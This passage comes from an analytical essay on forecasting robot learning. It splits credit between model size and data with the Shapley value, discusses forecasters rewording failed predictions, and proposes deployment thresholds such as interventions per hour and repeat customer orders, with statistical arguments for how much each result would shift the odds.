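Using both the larger model and the larger dataset adds 56 points. If the data is added first, it accounts for 46 of those points and the model for 10. If the model is added first, it accounts for 38 and the data for 18. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages the two orders and credits 32 points to data and 24 to the model. In this case, the larger model and the larger dataset partly substitute for each other. In a simulated kitchen they reinforced each other, and the large model's lead over the same small model grew from 7.5 to 12.1 points as demonstrations increased. Developers who report only the finished system, or only one order, can therefore claim support for whichever forecast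 they prefer.

Rewording is the easiest of these problems to prevent, because forecasters can publish the exact wording, the probability and the name of an independent judge before the test starts. A camp's probabilities for a result and for its absence must add up to 100%, so a camp that would claim credit either way has in effect given each 50% and can gain very little. ARC Prize openly acknowledged that its expectation about wasted moves had failed, then added that it still holds for brute-force approaches. That narrower claim may well be correct, but it is a new forecast and does not make the old one right.

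### Proposed deployment measures

Records of paid work avoid several of these problems, because a customer who pays for a robot doesn't care which benchmark leaked or which harness the maker chose. The thresholds below are proposals and apply to jobs that involve inserting, fastening or handling soft objects, which excludes dancing and carrying totes.

| Measure | Threshold | Deadline | What it would mean |
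|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations needed at a new site | The tenth site needs at most a fifth as many as the first, with the same base model | December 2027 | Meeting it favours robot data |
| Interventions per hour | At most one per eight hours at ten sites new to the robot, over 200 hours at each | December 2028 | Meeting it counts against touch and hardware |
| Repeat orders | Ten industrial customers each buy at least as many robots again after a year of paid use | December 2028 | Meeting it counts against touch and hardware |
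| Working life of hands | Half of at least 100 hands last 2,000 working hours | December 2028 | Missing it, while robots learn new jobs easily, favours touch and hardware |

An intervention should include any occasion when a person touches, resets or remotely steers the robot, and the clock should run for every scheduled hour. Makers should also report interventions per thousand completed operations, because a robot can halve its hourly rate by working at half speed. Short trials prove little. If a robot works T hours without any intervention, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as

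3 / T per hour

with 95% confidence. A maker therefore needs 24 trouble-free hours to show fewer than one intervention per eight-hour shift, and 3,000 to show fewer than one per thousand hours.

Repeat orders should come from buyers that are not investors in the maker, at a price that includes no government subsidy. Toyota's repeat order for Digit robots is the right kind of order, but the job is loading totes. A customer may also reorder to please its own shareholders, so repeat orders are stronger evidence when considered with the intervention records.

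Neither measure shows which ingredient made the difference, but makers could record whether each intervention was caused by a misread scene, a poor movement, a lost grip or a broken part. They could also install a new general model at a randomly chosen half of their sites and leave the robot recordings and hardware unchanged at all of them. Comparing the two halves would carry out the first of the six tests in real workplaces.

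Because the deadlines are early, meeting one of these criteria would shift the odds between the forecasts more than missing it would. Suppose an optimist about robot data gives the repeat-order threshold a 40% chance and a sceptic who shares Brooks's view gives it 3%. If ten customers reorder by December 2028, the odds shift towards the optimist's view by a factor of 13. If fewer do, the odds shift towards the sceptic's view by a factor of only 1.6, so it would take about five such misses, each on a separate question, to match the effect of one success.
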